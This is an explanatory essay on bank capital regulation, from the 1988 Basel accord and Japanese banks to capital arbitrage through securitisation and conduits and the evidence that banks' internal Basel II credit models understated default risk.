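At the peak the bank passes the 8% test comfortably, without having retained extra profit or sold new shares. Each extra 1 of unrealised gains adds 0.45 of capital, enough to support 5.6 of new loans to companies. When share prices halve, the bank's gains fall by 60%, because the original cost stays at 2. Its ratio drops to 6.3% even if every borrower is still repaying. To get back to 8%, it must raise 1.7 of new capital or cut its risk-weighted assets by about 21. If the United States and Britain had insisted on excluding the gains, the ratio would have stayed at 4.5%, stable but well short of the minimum.

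The Nikkei index of Japanese shares reached almost 39,000 at the end of 1989, when one leading securities house expected it to reach 80,000 by the mid-1990s, but it spent much of the early 1990s at around 19,000. In July 1991 the investment bank Salomon Brothers estimated how the index affected the capital ratios of the 11 city banks that remained after mergers. It found that eight would have ratios of at least 8% with the Nikkei at 22,500, but only one would at 18,500. Each fall of 1,000 points would lower the average ratio by about 0.2 percentage points.

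Banks responded much as the example suggests. Ito and Sasaki (2002), in *Impacts of the Basle Capital Standard on Japanese Banks' Behavior*, found that from 1990 to 1993 banks with lower capital ratios tended to issue more subordinated debt, which counted as supplementary capital, and to lend less. *The Effect of the Basel Accord on Bank Lending in Japan*, which covers 1982 to 1999, likewise reports that the 8% rule made loan growth at international banks more sensitive to their capital levels.

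As the crash pushed capital ratios down, bankers called for a weaker standard. A senior ministry official rejected the idea before a parliamentary committee in May 1992, and that year the ministry finally got capital requirements written into Japanese law. But when some major banks began to miss the minimum, regulators changed the accounting rules for shareholdings, which raised the reported ratios without improving the banks' actual capital.

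### Four explanations of the accord

Kapstein sees the accord as a way out of the regulator's dilemma. All countries stood to gain from safer banks, but each regulator preferred to let the others tighten their rules first. In his account, the United States and Britain overcame this by putting countries that held back at a disadvantage. Japan gave up some business, but it got safer banks at home and safer trading partners abroad.

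Oatley and Nabors (1998), in *Redistributive Cooperation*, reject the idea that the accord brought joint gains. They argue that American politicians pursued it because they needed to satisfy both voters angry about the Latin American debt crisis and banks afraid of losing business to Japan. An international standard could satisfy both groups, with foreign banks bearing much of the cost. Oatley, in *The Dilemmas of International Financial Regulation*, adds that governments could have kept their own banks safe with national rules and needed to agree only on matters such as who would oversee and insure a multinational bank.

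Japan's signature is consistent with this view. Oatley and Nabors argue that the United States used its market power to remove the status quo as an option. Suppose lax rules had given Japanese banks a gain of 5 from business taken from foreign rivals. A common standard would reduce that gain to 0, while being shut out of New York and London would turn it into a loss of 3. Japan would sign to avoid the loss, but would still be 5 worse off than before.

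Simmons (2001), in *The International Politics of Harmonization*, puts more weight on incentives to copy. She treats the United States and Britain as the dominant financial centres and asks whether other countries have a reason to copy their rules, and whether the centres suffer if those countries do not. Where others have a reason to copy, market forces can spread a rule with little political pressure. Bank capital is one of her cases. Once investors treat an 8% capital ratio as the mark of a sound bank, a bank below it may have to pay more to borrow, so its government has a reason to adopt the standard even without threats.

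The political scientist David Singer, whose 2007 book Blom summarises, sees the accord as the result of regulators trying to balance stability against international competitiveness. His account is close to Kapstein's regulator's dilemma, but better explains why the push came from the United States when it did. In quiet times a regulator can find a capital requirement that satisfies both the public and the banks, but after 1982 American regulators could not. Japan had no banking crisis and its banks were growing fast, so its regulators should have had much less reason to want a common standard.

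### Evidence from bank share prices

Wagster (1996), in *Impact of the 1988 Basle Accord on International Banks*, found that shareholders of Japanese banks gained 31.63%, while the effects on shareholders elsewhere were not statistically significant. This is nearly the opposite of what should have happened if the accord moved income from Japanese banks to American ones, since news of it would then have hurt Japanese bank shares and helped American ones. Wagster concluded that the accord had not removed the Japanese banks' advantage in pricing loans.

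Researchers who do this kind of study usually first estimate how a bank's shares normally move with the stock market, then treat any extra movement around an announcement as the effect of the news. Suppose a bank's shares normally rise 1.2% when the market rises 1%. If they rise 5% while the market rises 2%, the extra return is 2.6%.

Wagster's result is the strongest evidence against Oatley and Nabors, but it is not conclusive, because share prices react to the difference between the news and what investors expected. In the example of Japan's choices, investors who feared −3 would have bid up Japanese bank shares on learning that the outcome was 0, even though the banks had lost the 5 they started with. Some of the measured gain could therefore reflect relief that Japan had won its concession and kept its access to New York and London. Investors in the late 1980s also did not know that share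 prices were about to halve. Quillin also concludes that financial markets saw the accord as a victory for Japanese banks, but this is not independent confirmation because he relies on Wagster's figures.

An earlier study, *The wealth effects of the risk-based capital requirement in banking* (1990), found that shares in a sample of large banks generally fell when the Basel Committee announced that it intended to set a minimum capital requirement, and that banks short of capital lost the most. This suggests that shareholders saw the requirement as a cost. Japanese banks may have avoided that cost because the 45% rule let them comply cheaply.

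*Market Reaction to National Discretion in Implementing the Basle Accord* covers banks in the United States, Japan, Canada and Britain. Investors reacted favourably to some countries' announcements about how they would apply the accord and unfavourably to others'. Some of the gains and losses may therefore have come from choices the accord left to each country.

### Equal ratios and unequal competition

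*In Search of a Level Playing Field* (Scott and Iwahara, 1995) compared how Japan and the United States put the accord into practice. It concluded that the accord had not significantly levelled competition between the two countries' banks, because government support for banks, accounting and tax rules, and styles of regulation still differed.

Government support alone could outweigh the effect of a common capital ratio. Two banks, each with capital of 8 and debts of 92, would report the same ratio. If lenders expected a government to rescue the first bank and charged it 0.2 percentage points less interest, it would save about 0.18 a year, which would add 2.3 percentage points to its return on capital.

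Scott and Iwahara's conclusion counts against the claim that the accord shifted much business from Japan to the United States. It provides little evidence about whether American politicians had hoped for such a shift. Nor does it mean that the Committee failed, since it aimed only at "diminishing an existing source of competitive inequality", and capital rules were one source among several.

### Evidence from the negotiations

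Records of the talks give some support to Kapstein. Tamura notes that by October 1986, before the Anglo-American agreement, banking supervisors meeting in Amsterdam reported broad agreement on what should count as capital and on using risk-weighted ratios. The members had worked out much of this together over several years, although Goodhart's archival history shows that at first they only described their differences. Shared concern had led them to common methods of measurement, but they agreed on a common minimum only after the United States and Britain acted.

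The bargaining over unrealised gains is harder to explain by American power alone. The United States and Britain had wanted to count none of the gains, Japan had asked for 70%, and they settled on 45%. Tamura also finds that Japan's regulators and banks considered the deal a success in 1988. Tamura's account rests partly on confidential interviews with people who had reason to call the deal a success. Blom mentions off-the-record interviews from the 1990s that contradict Oatley and Nabors, but outsiders cannot check those either.

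Market pressure of the kind Simmons describes is hard to find in Japan before the accord, when banks with capital of about 3% of their assets had top credit ratings. It became more visible afterwards. An officer at Dai-ichi Kangyo Bank said the bank would advertise its capital ratio once it was well above 8%, and a ministry official warned that lenient rules would cause an international crisis of confidence in Japan's banks. But investors respond to the ratio they can see, so a government can relieve the pressure for a while by changing the accounting rules, as Japan did.

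Singer's explanation fits the United States well but Japan less well. Japan's ministry faced no banking crisis, but it wanted the country's banks to hold more capital, and they had repeatedly defeated its attempts to require it. Foreign pressure helped the ministry against the banks. It is hard to say whether Japan as a whole gained, partly because the ministry and the banks wanted different things, and partly because nobody knows how much capital the banks would have held in 1990 without that pressure.

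## How banks moved risk outside the 1988 risk weights

Rising share prices helped Japanese banks reach 8%. Banks in any country could improve their ratios in another way, because the 1988 accord gave every company loan the same risk weight of 100%. A bank needed capital of 8 for a loan of 100, whether the borrower was the safest company in the country or close to bankruptcy. Greenspan (1998), in his speech *The Role of Capital in Optimal Banking Supervision and Regulation* as chairman of the Federal Reserve, said that large American banks' own estimates of the capital needed for such loans ranged from less than 1% to well over 30%.

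This gap invited regulatory arbitrage, which means rearranging business to lower the measured requirement without lowering the risk.

### Swapping safe loans for risky ones

Suppose a bank has lent 50 to safe companies and 50 to risky ones. It estimates that it needs capital equal to 2% of the safe loans and 14% of the risky ones.

| | Safe loans | Risky loans | Required capital | Capital needed by the bank's own estimate |
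|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50 | 50 | 8 | 8 |
| After selling the safe loans | 0 | 50 | 4 | 7 |
| After lending the proceeds to risky companies | 0 | 100 | 8 | 14 |

At the start, the 8% rule requires too much capital for the safe loans and too little for the risky ones, but the right amount on average. By the end, the bank earns more interest and reports the same capital ratio, but it has little more than half the capital it thinks it needs.

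*Capital Requirements and Bank Behaviour* (Jackson, Furfine and colleagues, 1999) calls this cherry-picking and describes it as the oldest form of capital arbitrage. The paper reviews more than 130 research papers on the accord for the Basel Committee. The average capital ratio of major banks in the member countries had risen from 9.3% in 1988 to 11.2% in 1996, and the Committee wanted to know how much of that improvement was real.

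The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, argues that the accord encouraged banks to take more risk without adding enough capital. Jackson and colleagues reviewed research on this question, but it was too weak to settle the matter. Furlong's 1988 study used share prices to infer how risky the assets of 98 American banking groups were. Risk doubled after American regulators introduced minimum capital ratios in 1981, but it rose just as much at banks that already had plenty of capital. Sheldon's 1996 study of 219 banks in several countries found that risk rose in the United States and fell in Japan between 1987 and 1994. Neither study properly controlled for other changes in those years. The available data also did not show how risky a bank's loans were within a single risk weight, which is where cherry-picking happens.

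### A securitisation in numbers

A bank that sells a loan outright gives up the profit on it. Securitisation let banks remove loans from their risk-weighted assets while keeping much of the profit and risk. For example, a pool of good company loans worth 100 needs capital of 8.

1. The bank sells the loans to a vehicle, a legally separate company that exists only to own them.
2. The vehicle pays with 97 that it raises by selling securities to investors and 3 that it borrows from the bank.
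3. The vehicle repays the investors first, so the first 3 of any losses on the pool fall on the bank.
4. Because the bank's 3 is enough to absorb the losses of all but very bad years, a rating agency gives the investors' securities a high rating.

The next table adds some invented odds.

| Chance | Loss on the pool | Borne by the bank | Borne by investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 9% | 3 | 3 | 0 |
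| 1% | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| Average | 1.27 | 1.20 | 0.07 |

The bank still bears about 94% of the expected losses. American rules required it to hold capital equal to the full amount it still had at risk, so its capital requirement falls from 8 to 3. The freed 5 can support another 62.5 of company loans.

In this version the bank has enough capital for the pool, since it cannot lose more than 3 on it. The old requirement of 8 was more than such a safe pool needed, and the surplus helped protect the bank against losses on its riskier loans. Now that the bank has used the surplus to lend more, it has less protection against those losses.

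The capital saving was largest for the safest loans. If investors had insisted that the bank absorb losses of up to 8% of the loans' value, its capital requirement would have stayed at 8%. For consumer loans and the better company loans, Jackson and colleagues report that absorbing less than 4% could be enough to earn the securities an investment-grade rating. The rules therefore encouraged banks to move their safest loans off their books and keep the riskier ones.

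Banks could reduce their required capital further by having the vehicle make the loans itself. Because the bank had never owned the loans, American rules treated its exposure of 3 like any other loan and required capital of 8% of that amount, or 0.24. The bank could still lose the full 3, more than twelve times the capital it had to hold. Jackson and colleagues compare the methods for a bank whose capital, including loan-loss reserves, is 24.

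| | Loans still on the bank's books | First losses it bears on the other loans | Risk-weighted assets | Capital ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps all its loans | 200 | – | 200 | 12.0% |
| Sells 40 and keeps none of the risk | 160 | 0 | 160 | 15.0% |
| Sells 42 and bears the first 2 of losses | 158 | 2 | 172.4 | 13.9% |
| Has a vehicle make 42 of loans and bears the first 2 of losses | 158 | 2 | 160 | 15.0% |

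The bank in the last row reports the same ratio as the bank that passed on all the risk of the loans it sold. Some banks cut their capital requirement on securitised loans to zero by promising investors early repayment if the loans began to go bad, instead of giving a guarantee. The accord required no capital against this promise.

In March 1998 the ten largest American banking groups had more than $200 billion of securitised assets outstanding, not counting mortgages. This equalled about a quarter of their risk-weighted loans on average, and close to half at several of them. These figures probably overstate arbitrage in one way, because banks also securitise loans to borrow more cheaply or from a wider range of investors. But they leave out simple cherry-picking and deals done through credit derivatives. David Jones, a Federal Reserve economist who took part in the review, found in his own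 2000 survey of the methods that banks routinely used them to push the effective capital requirement on some portfolios well below 8%.

### Credit lines of under a year

The accord also favoured short-term lending. A loan to a bank outside the favoured group of countries had a risk weight of 100% if it ran for more than a year, but only 20% if it ran for less. Cutting the term from 13 months to 11 therefore lowered the capital required on a loan of 100 from 8 to 1.6. Jackson and colleagues found that, among countries with equal credit ratings, a larger share of lending to those outside the group was short-term. The Cato Institute argues that this incentive contributed to the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98, when short-term lenders could withdraw quickly.

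Promises to lend had a similar dividing line, at one year. If a promise lasted longer than that, the bank had to count half the amount as already lent. Otherwise it counted nothing until the borrower drew on the promise. A bank could therefore avoid counting a longer promise by making it for just under a year and then renewing it.

Banks built a large business on this exemption. *Securitization without risk transfer* (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2013) describes how it worked. A bank set up a vehicle that bought mortgages, company loans and other assets, typically maturing in three to five years. The vehicle paid for them with commercial paper, a short-term IOU that usually fell due within 30 days. It repaid each batch of paper by selling another. The buyers were mostly money market funds, which wanted something as safe as a bank deposit, so the sponsoring bank promised to pay them if the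 vehicle could not sell new paper.

The capital requirement depended on the wording of that promise. If the bank promised to pay regardless of what happened to the assets, it had given a credit guarantee and needed as much capital as if it owned them. If it promised to pay only while the assets were not in default, it had given a liquidity guarantee. American and most European regulators required no capital for this, reasoning that it covered a temporary shortage of buyers and left the risk of bad loans with investors.

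Banks wrote the definition of default so that it left investors with almost none of that risk. Suppose a vehicle owns mortgages of 100, and the guarantee lapses once 10% of the borrowers have fallen behind. Over several months the share in arrears climbs from 2% to 6%, and the mortgages are now worth only 90. Investors notice and stop buying new paper. Their existing paper falls due within weeks, long before arrears reach 10%, so the guarantee still holds. The bank pays them 100, takes over mortgages worth 90 and loses 10. (In practice banks also gave full credit guarantees on 5% to 10% of the assets, so they held a little capital.)

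### Two attempts to close the gap

The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts in similar vehicles. America's accounting standards board then reviewed the rules and in December 2003 told banks to put the vehicles on their balance sheets. That would have raised the banks' capital requirements, but in July 2004 American bank regulators permanently exempted the vehicles' assets from those requirements. They required banks to hold capital against liquidity guarantees at a tenth of the normal rate, or 0.8 on assets of 100.

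American banks also had to meet a minimum ratio of capital to total assets, with no risk weights. They avoided this requirement too, by keeping vehicles off their balance sheets. Accounting rules allowed this if an outsider agreed to bear a vehicle's expected losses. Expected losses on highly rated assets were tiny, so the notes that banks sold to transfer them came to about 0.1% of the assets. Citigroup restructured two vehicles with $93 billion of paper and kept less than $1 billion of their assets on its books.

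The amount of asset-backed commercial paper hardly changed from late 2001 to late 2004, while the rules were uncertain. After the exemption, the amount that commercial banks supported with liquidity guarantees grew from $500 billion in September 2004 to $900 billion in July 2007. Spain and Portugal required banks to hold full capital against assets in the vehicles, and their banks sponsored no such vehicles.

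Acharya and colleagues also used the accounts of 126 large American and European banks from 2000 to 2006 to study the banks' motive. Banks with less capital relative to total assets made more use of liquidity guarantees. Guaranteed paper averaged 25% of a bank's capital, and it was lower by about 10% of capital when the bank's ratio was 2.6 percentage points higher. Credit guarantees, which gave investors nearly the same protection but saved no capital, did not follow this pattern. That is good evidence that the capital saving mattered. The link with the official risk-weighted ratio was too weak to be statistically significant, as one would expect if banks were using the vehicles to keep that ratio up.

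### Who bore the losses in 2007–08

On 9 August 2007 the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds that had invested in American mortgages. Within a day the extra interest the vehicles paid on overnight paper rose from 0.10 to 1.50 percentage points. By December outstanding paper had fallen from $1.3 trillion to $833 billion.

Acharya and colleagues used reports from the rating agency Moody's, which covered nearly every vehicle. In January 2007 there were 301 vehicles with $1,236 billion of paper, and liquidity guarantees covered 61% of it. They found that holders of 97.5% of the paper held in July 2007 got their money back by the end of 2008. No vehicle with a credit or liquidity guarantee defaulted, but some with weaker guarantees did, such as vehicles that could postpone repayment.

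The assets themselves had lost value, and most of that loss went to the sponsors.

| Assumed loss on the assets | Loss to sponsors | Loss to outside investors |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $68 billion | $1.7 billion |
| 15% | $204 billion | $5.2 billion |

Nobody has published the true loss rates, and Acharya and colleagues call the dollar totals only suggestive. The split between sponsors and investors is firmer, because it rests on which vehicles repaid. (State Street, one of the few banks to publish a figure, reported a loss that works out at 22.6% of its vehicles' assets before tax.)

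A full 8% requirement would have forced the 30 largest sponsors to hold $69 billion more capital, an increase of 6.1%. Some sponsors were far more exposed than the average. Sachsen Landesbank, a German state-owned bank, had $1.3 billion of capital and guaranteed $12.5 billion of paper. It could not honour its guarantees and had to be rescued on 17 August 2007.

### The case for arbitrage

Greenspan argued in 1998 that arbitrage was "not necessarily undesirable" and could act as a safety valve where the rules required too much capital. Suppose a loan of 100 to a very safe company needs only 1 of capital, but the rules make a bank hold 8. A lender outside the rules can charge less, so the bank would lose its safest customers and be left with the risky ones. Securitising the safe loans lets the bank keep making them while holding capital closer to their actual risk.

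He also saw that if banks moved out every loan that needed less than 8% capital, the loans left behind would all need more. A bank that needed 15% capital by its own analysis but held 12% would still look well capitalised to its regulator.

His defence is reasonable for a securitisation like the one above, where investors take the worst losses and the bank holds capital for the rest. It doesn't fit the commercial paper vehicles well, because their sponsors were exposed to nearly all the risk and held almost no capital for it. One could still argue that 8% capital was too much for highly rated assets. It would have fully covered a 5% loss, but only just over half of a 15% loss.

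The savings were small, but a bank that had to hold full capital would probably not have set up a vehicle at all. The two banks whose figures Acharya and colleagues cite earned fees of about 0.10% a year on what they had guaranteed, while Acharya and colleagues estimate that full capital would have cost about 0.40%. Kashyap, Stein and Hanson estimated a much lower cost for bank capital, 2.5 basis points for each percentage point, but for a requirement of 8% that still comes to 0.20%, twice the fees.

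### The pressure for finer risk measures

By the late 1990s, long before the losses of 2007, regulators could see that using one weight for all company loans gave banks a reason to keep the riskier ones, and that the largest banks' capital ratios were becoming hard to interpret. Greenspan thought that adding "more and more layers of arbitrary regulation" would make things worse. He wanted supervisors to draw on the methods banks already used to measure their risks.

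The Basel Committee's *A new capital adequacy framework* (June 1999) announced that a new system would replace the 1988 accord. Most banks would use a revised version of the existing weights, but some sophisticated banks could base their capital requirements on their own credit ratings of borrowers. The proposal grew into Basel II, which raised the capital requirement for liquidity guarantees under its standard method from zero to a fifth of the normal rate. But Basel II also lowered the weights on the highly rated securities that many of the vehicles owned.

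Measuring risk more closely left banks less room for cherry-picking, provided the measurements were right. At the conference where Greenspan spoke, and on the same day, David Jones and his Federal Reserve colleague John Mingo presented a paper listing their doubts about how reliable banks' credit models were.

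## How banks' own credit models lowered their required capital

Basel II gave banks two ways to calculate the capital they needed for loans. Under the standard method, a loan to a company with no agency rating had a risk weight of 100%, as in 1988. Under the internal ratings-based approach, a bank estimated how likely each borrower was to default, and a formula from the Basel Committee turned the estimate into a capital requirement. Loans to riskier borrowers now required more capital, so a bank gained much less by swapping safe loans for risky ones. But it could lower its capital requirement by underestimating the risk of the loans it already had.

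The approach has two versions, and supervisors must approve a bank's models in both. In the foundation version, banks estimate only the probability that a borrower will default, and regulators set the other inputs. In the advanced version, banks also estimate how much the borrower would owe at default and how much of that the bank would lose.

### From default probability to capital

According to the Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005), a bank should cover its average yearly loss from defaults with interest income and money it has set aside, and use capital to cover the larger losses of worse years. The Committee wanted banks to have enough capital that losses would exceed it only once in a thousand years on average. It chose such a strict target partly to allow for errors in banks' own estimates.

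For each 1 lent to a company, the formula is:

capital = LGD × (D − PD) × maturity adjustment

D = N[(G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) ÷ √(1 − R)]

- PD is the probability of default, the share of similar borrowers that the bank expects to default within a year.
- LGD is the loss given default, the share of the loan that the bank would lose after selling any collateral.
- D is the share of these borrowers that would default in the one-in-a-thousand year. N is the normal distribution function and G is its inverse. G(PD) marks how far a company's assets must fall before it defaults, and G(0.999), about 3.09, stands for a terrible year in the whole economy.
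- R is the correlation, which measures how closely borrowers' fortunes follow the economy. It runs from 0.24 for the safest companies to 0.12 for the riskiest, which more often fail for reasons of their own. For large companies it is almost exactly 0.12 + 0.12 × e^(−50 × PD).
- The maturity adjustment raises the requirement for longer loans, because the borrower has more time to get into trouble. For a loan of M years it is (1 + (M − 2.5) × b) ÷ (1 − 1.5 × b), where b = (0.11852 − 0.05478 × ln PD)².

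The Committee subtracts PD from D because banks should already have covered the average loss. Multiplying the result by 12.5 gives the risk weight, since a 100% weight corresponds to 8% capital.

The capital required for a loan does not depend on what else the bank owns. The Committee thought measuring how each new loan fitted into a portfolio would be too complex for most banks and supervisors, so it assumed every bank spread its lending widely. It left supervisors to deal with banks whose lending was concentrated.

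Here is the calculation for a loan of 100 with a loss given default (LGD) of 45% and a maturity of 2.5 years, first with a default probability of 1% and then with 0.5%.

| | PD of 1% | PD of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation (R) | 0.193 | 0.213 |
| Default rate in the terrible year (D) | 14.0% | 9.8% |
| Loss in that year | 6.31 | 4.40 |
| Average yearly loss | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| Difference | 5.86 | 4.17 |
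| Maturity adjustment | 1.26 | 1.33 |
| Required capital | 7.39 | 5.57 |
| Risk weight | 92.3% | 69.6% |

The Committee's table, reproduced in *Illustrative IRB Risk Weights* (2019), gives the same risk weights, 92.32% and 69.61%. Halving the estimated probability of default cuts required capital by about a quarter, or €182 million on loans of €10 billion.

In the same table, a default probability of 1.3% gives almost exactly the old weight of 100%. A loan to a company with a default probability of 0.03% requires capital of 1.2 per 100, and one to a company with a probability of 20% requires 19.1. Varying the requirement in this way addressed the complaint that one weight covered every company. But required capital rises much faster with default probability for safe borrowers than for risky ones. Lowering an estimate from 1% to 0.5% reduces required capital by 1.82 per 100, while lowering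 it from 3% to 2.5% reduces it by only 0.50.

In the advanced version, a bank can reduce its required capital even further by lowering its estimate of loss given default (LGD), the share of a loan it expects to lose if the borrower defaults. Required capital is proportional to LGD, so halving the estimate halves the requirement.

The formula is still in force in the Basel Committee's rules, with some changes. The chapter that contains it, *IRB approach*, multiplies the correlation by 1.25 for loans to financial institutions with assets of at least $100 billion.

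### How an estimate can come out too low

A typical model relates past defaults to figures in companies' accounts, such as debt and profits, and banks may add judgments about factors like the quality of management. A bank can lower its estimates of default risk without falsifying anything, by choosing the more favourable of two defensible methods or data periods, or by giving less weight to bad news that has not yet reached a borrower's accounts.

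Supervisors have trouble noticing when a bank understates its risk, especially with safe borrowers. Suppose a bank reports an annual default probability of 0.05% for each of 100 borrowers, when the true figure is 0.5%. There is a 61% chance that none of them will default in a given year, which would seem to confirm the bank's figure. Many banks had more than 100 models with thousands of parameters, and supervisors checked them one at a time.

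A model can also lower a bank's required capital even if it is right on average. Suppose half of a bank's loans have a true default probability of 1% and half have 2.5%. If the bank's model estimates 0.5% and 3%, the average is still 1.75%, so the model passes a test that compares average estimates with average defaults. But required capital falls from 8.6 to 7.9 per 100 of loans, because the same change in estimated default probability changes required capital more for the safer half.

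Banks could also save capital by choosing which loans to move to the new approach. Suppose the standard method requires 8 units of capital for each of two portfolios, while models built honestly would require 5 for one and 9 for the other. A bank that moves both needs 14 units, but a bank that moves only the first needs 13. Under Basel II, banks were therefore expected to move nearly all their portfolios eventually, though a bank might still try to start with those that saved the most capital. The European Union has since relaxed this requirement. According to the European Central Bank, which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, the latest EU rules let banks use models selectively. A transitional arrangement until July 2027 lets banks apply to return portfolios to simpler methods (ECB, 2025).

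Banks' estimates can be too low even when no bank is trying to save capital. If three banks put a company's default probability at 0.3%, 0.5% and 0.7%, the most optimistic bank will probably offer the cheapest loan and be the one to make it. Only that bank's estimate counts towards required capital. The models may be right on average, but the estimates for the loans actually made will be too low.

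### German loans under both methods

Germany phased in the new approach, which made it possible to test banks' estimates. A bank had to show it had used a model internally for at least three years, and supervisors approved one portfolio at a time. So for several years a bank had some loans under its own models and others under the standard method. It estimated default probabilities for both groups, but only the estimates for the first group affected its required capital.

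*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) used the German central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million from 2008 to 2012. Of the 1,603 banks in the data, 45 had adopted the new approach, and those 45 made about half of the loans. The next table compares the two groups of loans at those banks.

| | Loans under banks' own models | Loans under the standard method |
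|---|---|---|
| Average estimated default probability | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, lowest and highest year | 2.1–3.0% | 1.9–2.6% |
| Average risk weight by the formula | 49% | 59% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

Banks' estimates of default were below the actual default rate in all five years for loans where the estimates affected required capital. For the same banks' other loans, the estimates were about right in 2008 and slightly too high afterwards. The recession alone can't explain this difference, because the banks held both groups of loans through it.

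The groups might have contained different kinds of companies, so Behn and colleagues also looked at firms that borrowed from two of these banks, only one of which had moved its loan to the new approach. Both banks estimated the chance that the same firm would default within a year, but the estimates that counted towards capital were 22% to 29% lower than the other bank's. For a typical firm, correcting the gap would have raised required capital from 5.19 to between 5.85 and 6.09 per 100 lent.

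The largest errors occurred where the formula rewarded them most. Here are the loans under banks' own models, in four groups of equal number.

| Estimated default probability | Actual defaults compared with the estimate | Required capital per 100, from estimates | Required capital per 100, from actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | almost 10 times | 1.9 | 6.1 |
| 0.1–0.4% | 4.5 times | 3.9 | 7.8 |
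| 0.4–1.1% | 2.7 times | 6.7 | 9.4 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 times | 13.5 | 14.3 |

Using actual default rates would have raised the banks' required capital for the unsecured part of these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%. The safest-looking group accounted for €24.4 billion of this. These totals are rough because they apply a formula meant for average default rates to rates from a few crisis and recovery years. The comparison between banks lending to the same firm is more reliable.

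Banks with less capital also gave lower risk estimates for the same firm in the same year. For loans from the best-capitalised banks, the estimates were too high rather than too low.

Banks charged more interest on the loans they had marked as safer, even when lending to the same firm, which suggests that their loan officers saw the risk. Behn and colleagues had to work out the interest rates from repayment schedules and company accounts, and could do so for only a small part of the sample. The problem was mostly in new lending, so banks were not simply lowering the figures on old loans when a portfolio moved to the new approach. By 2010, default rates exceeded estimates by about one percentage point more for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before.

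That pattern could arise because a bank overlooks bad news about new borrowers or because it wins business wherever its model is too optimistic. Behn and colleagues think the most natural explanation is that banks deliberately reduced their required capital, but they do not accuse the banks of fraud and cannot rule out that some of the bias was unconscious. They have stronger evidence against the explanation that rigid rules stopped banks from correcting their models. In the advanced version, where banks had more freedom, risk weights were lower than in the foundation version and losses were higher.

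The 45 banks that used their own credit models increased their lending by about 9% relative to the others. Most smaller banks could not afford the models, so a reform meant to match capital to risk also shifted business towards the largest banks.

### Evidence from other countries

Data from abroad are less detailed but show a similar link with weak capital. *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights* (Mariathasan and Merrouche, 2013) covers 115 banks in 21 OECD countries from 2004 to 2010. After supervisors approved a bank's models, its risk-weighted assets fell by 2.9 percentage points as a share of total assets. This raised the average bank's capital ratio by about 0.64 percentage points.

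Regulators had set the formula to require slightly less capital than the standard method, to compensate banks for the cost of building models, so a fall of that size is not suspicious by itself. The differences between banks are more suspicious, because risk weights fell most at banks that were short of capital, in countries where supervisors had weak legal powers, and where supervisors had many such banks to watch.

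Mariathasan and Merrouche also found that, among banks that failed, reported risk rose before failure only at those that had not adopted the new approach. At weakly capitalised banks that had adopted it, reported risk fell. Honest error is a less likely explanation because weakly capitalised banks did not have worse models in general, and they increased their dividends more than other banks after approval.

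In the United States, several banks often share one large loan, called a syndicated loan, and each estimates the borrower's default probability separately. Plosser and Santos, in *Banks' incentives and the quality of internal risk models*, compared these estimates and found that banks with less capital tended to report lower risk. Across a portfolio, the gap could reach one percentage point of default probability. They calculate that a gap that large could raise a typical portfolio's ratio of core capital by as much as a third, from 9% to 12%, for example.

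The bias was greater for large, risky and opaque loans, whose estimates are harder for outsiders to challenge. Low-capital banks' estimates also explained less of the variation in loan interest rates. In the published version of their paper, *Banks' incentives and inconsistent risk models*, Plosser and Santos interpret this as a sign that those estimates contained less information.

### The case that most differences are real

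Banks and some regulators reply that risk weights should differ between banks, because a bank that lends to governments takes less risk than one that lends to property developers. The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013) attributed about three-quarters of the variation in average risk weights to differences in the banks' assets, and the rest to the practices of banks and supervisors. The study covered more than 100 major banks, according to the Committee's announcement of the results, *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013). A study commissioned by AFME, which represents large banks in Europe, also supports the banks' argument.

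The Committee asked 32 international banks to rate the same governments, banks and companies. The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier but disagreed about how risky they were. For a bank with a capital ratio of 10%, differences in practice alone could move the reported figure anywhere from 8% to 12%, though most banks stayed within one percentage point. Mariathasan and Merrouche note that Britain's Financial Services Authority had also found a wide range of results when it asked banks to assess a common portfolio in 2010.

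Banks may rate the same borrower differently for reasons other than lowering their required capital. *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?* (Firestone and Rezende, 2013) compared how nine large American banks rated the same syndicated loans. Their estimates of the probability of default differed substantially, but only a few banks were consistently high or low. If every bank had been understating risk to a different degree, more of them should have been consistently high or low. *Banking on Disagreement* (Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues) traces the disagreement between American banks to several sources, including their credit models, their incentives and their access to private information about the borrower. For example, a bank that has dealt with a company for twenty years may have good reason to rate it differently than other banks do.

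The Committee's three-quarters figure and the German results are compatible because they measure different things. Suppose two banks own identical loans that need capital of 8, and both estimate that they need 5. Their estimates match, yet each bank is short by 3. Comparing banks with one another can reveal only inconsistency, so finding an error they share requires comparing their estimates with actual defaults. Behn and colleagues did this and found that the estimates were too low overall, even though the models behind them were better than the models for the other loans at distinguishing which borrowers would default. Both findings can hold because a bank can rank its borrowers well by risk and still underestimate every borrower's probability of default.

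The remaining quarter also matters, because a bank's methods alone could move its reported capital ratio by about two percentage points. Much of the debate over Basel III, as Mariathasan and Merrouche point out, was about changing the capital requirement by about that much. The link with weak capital appears in Germany, in the United States and across the OECD sample, and it is hard to explain by private information or differences in assets. The evidence is strong that some banks underestimated risk where it saved them capital. Nobody has shown how large the total effect was worldwide, and the German figure of 76% covers only company loans in and just after a crisis.

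### Supervisors and their own country's banks

National supervisors approved all of these models. In *Strategic Selection of Risk Models and Bank Capital Regulation*, Colliard (2019) uses a theoretical model to show why supervisors might knowingly accept low estimates of risk. If a national supervisor wants banks to hold less capital than an international authority requires, its best option is to tolerate biased models.

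Suppose an optimistic model lets a bank lend more, which is worth 4 to its home country. The model also raises the expected cost of the bank's failure by 6, but half of that falls on creditors abroad. The home country gains 1 while all countries together lose 2, so its supervisor faces the regulator's dilemma again. Lowering the 8% minimum would openly break the accord, but few outsiders would notice a supervisor approving an optimistic model.

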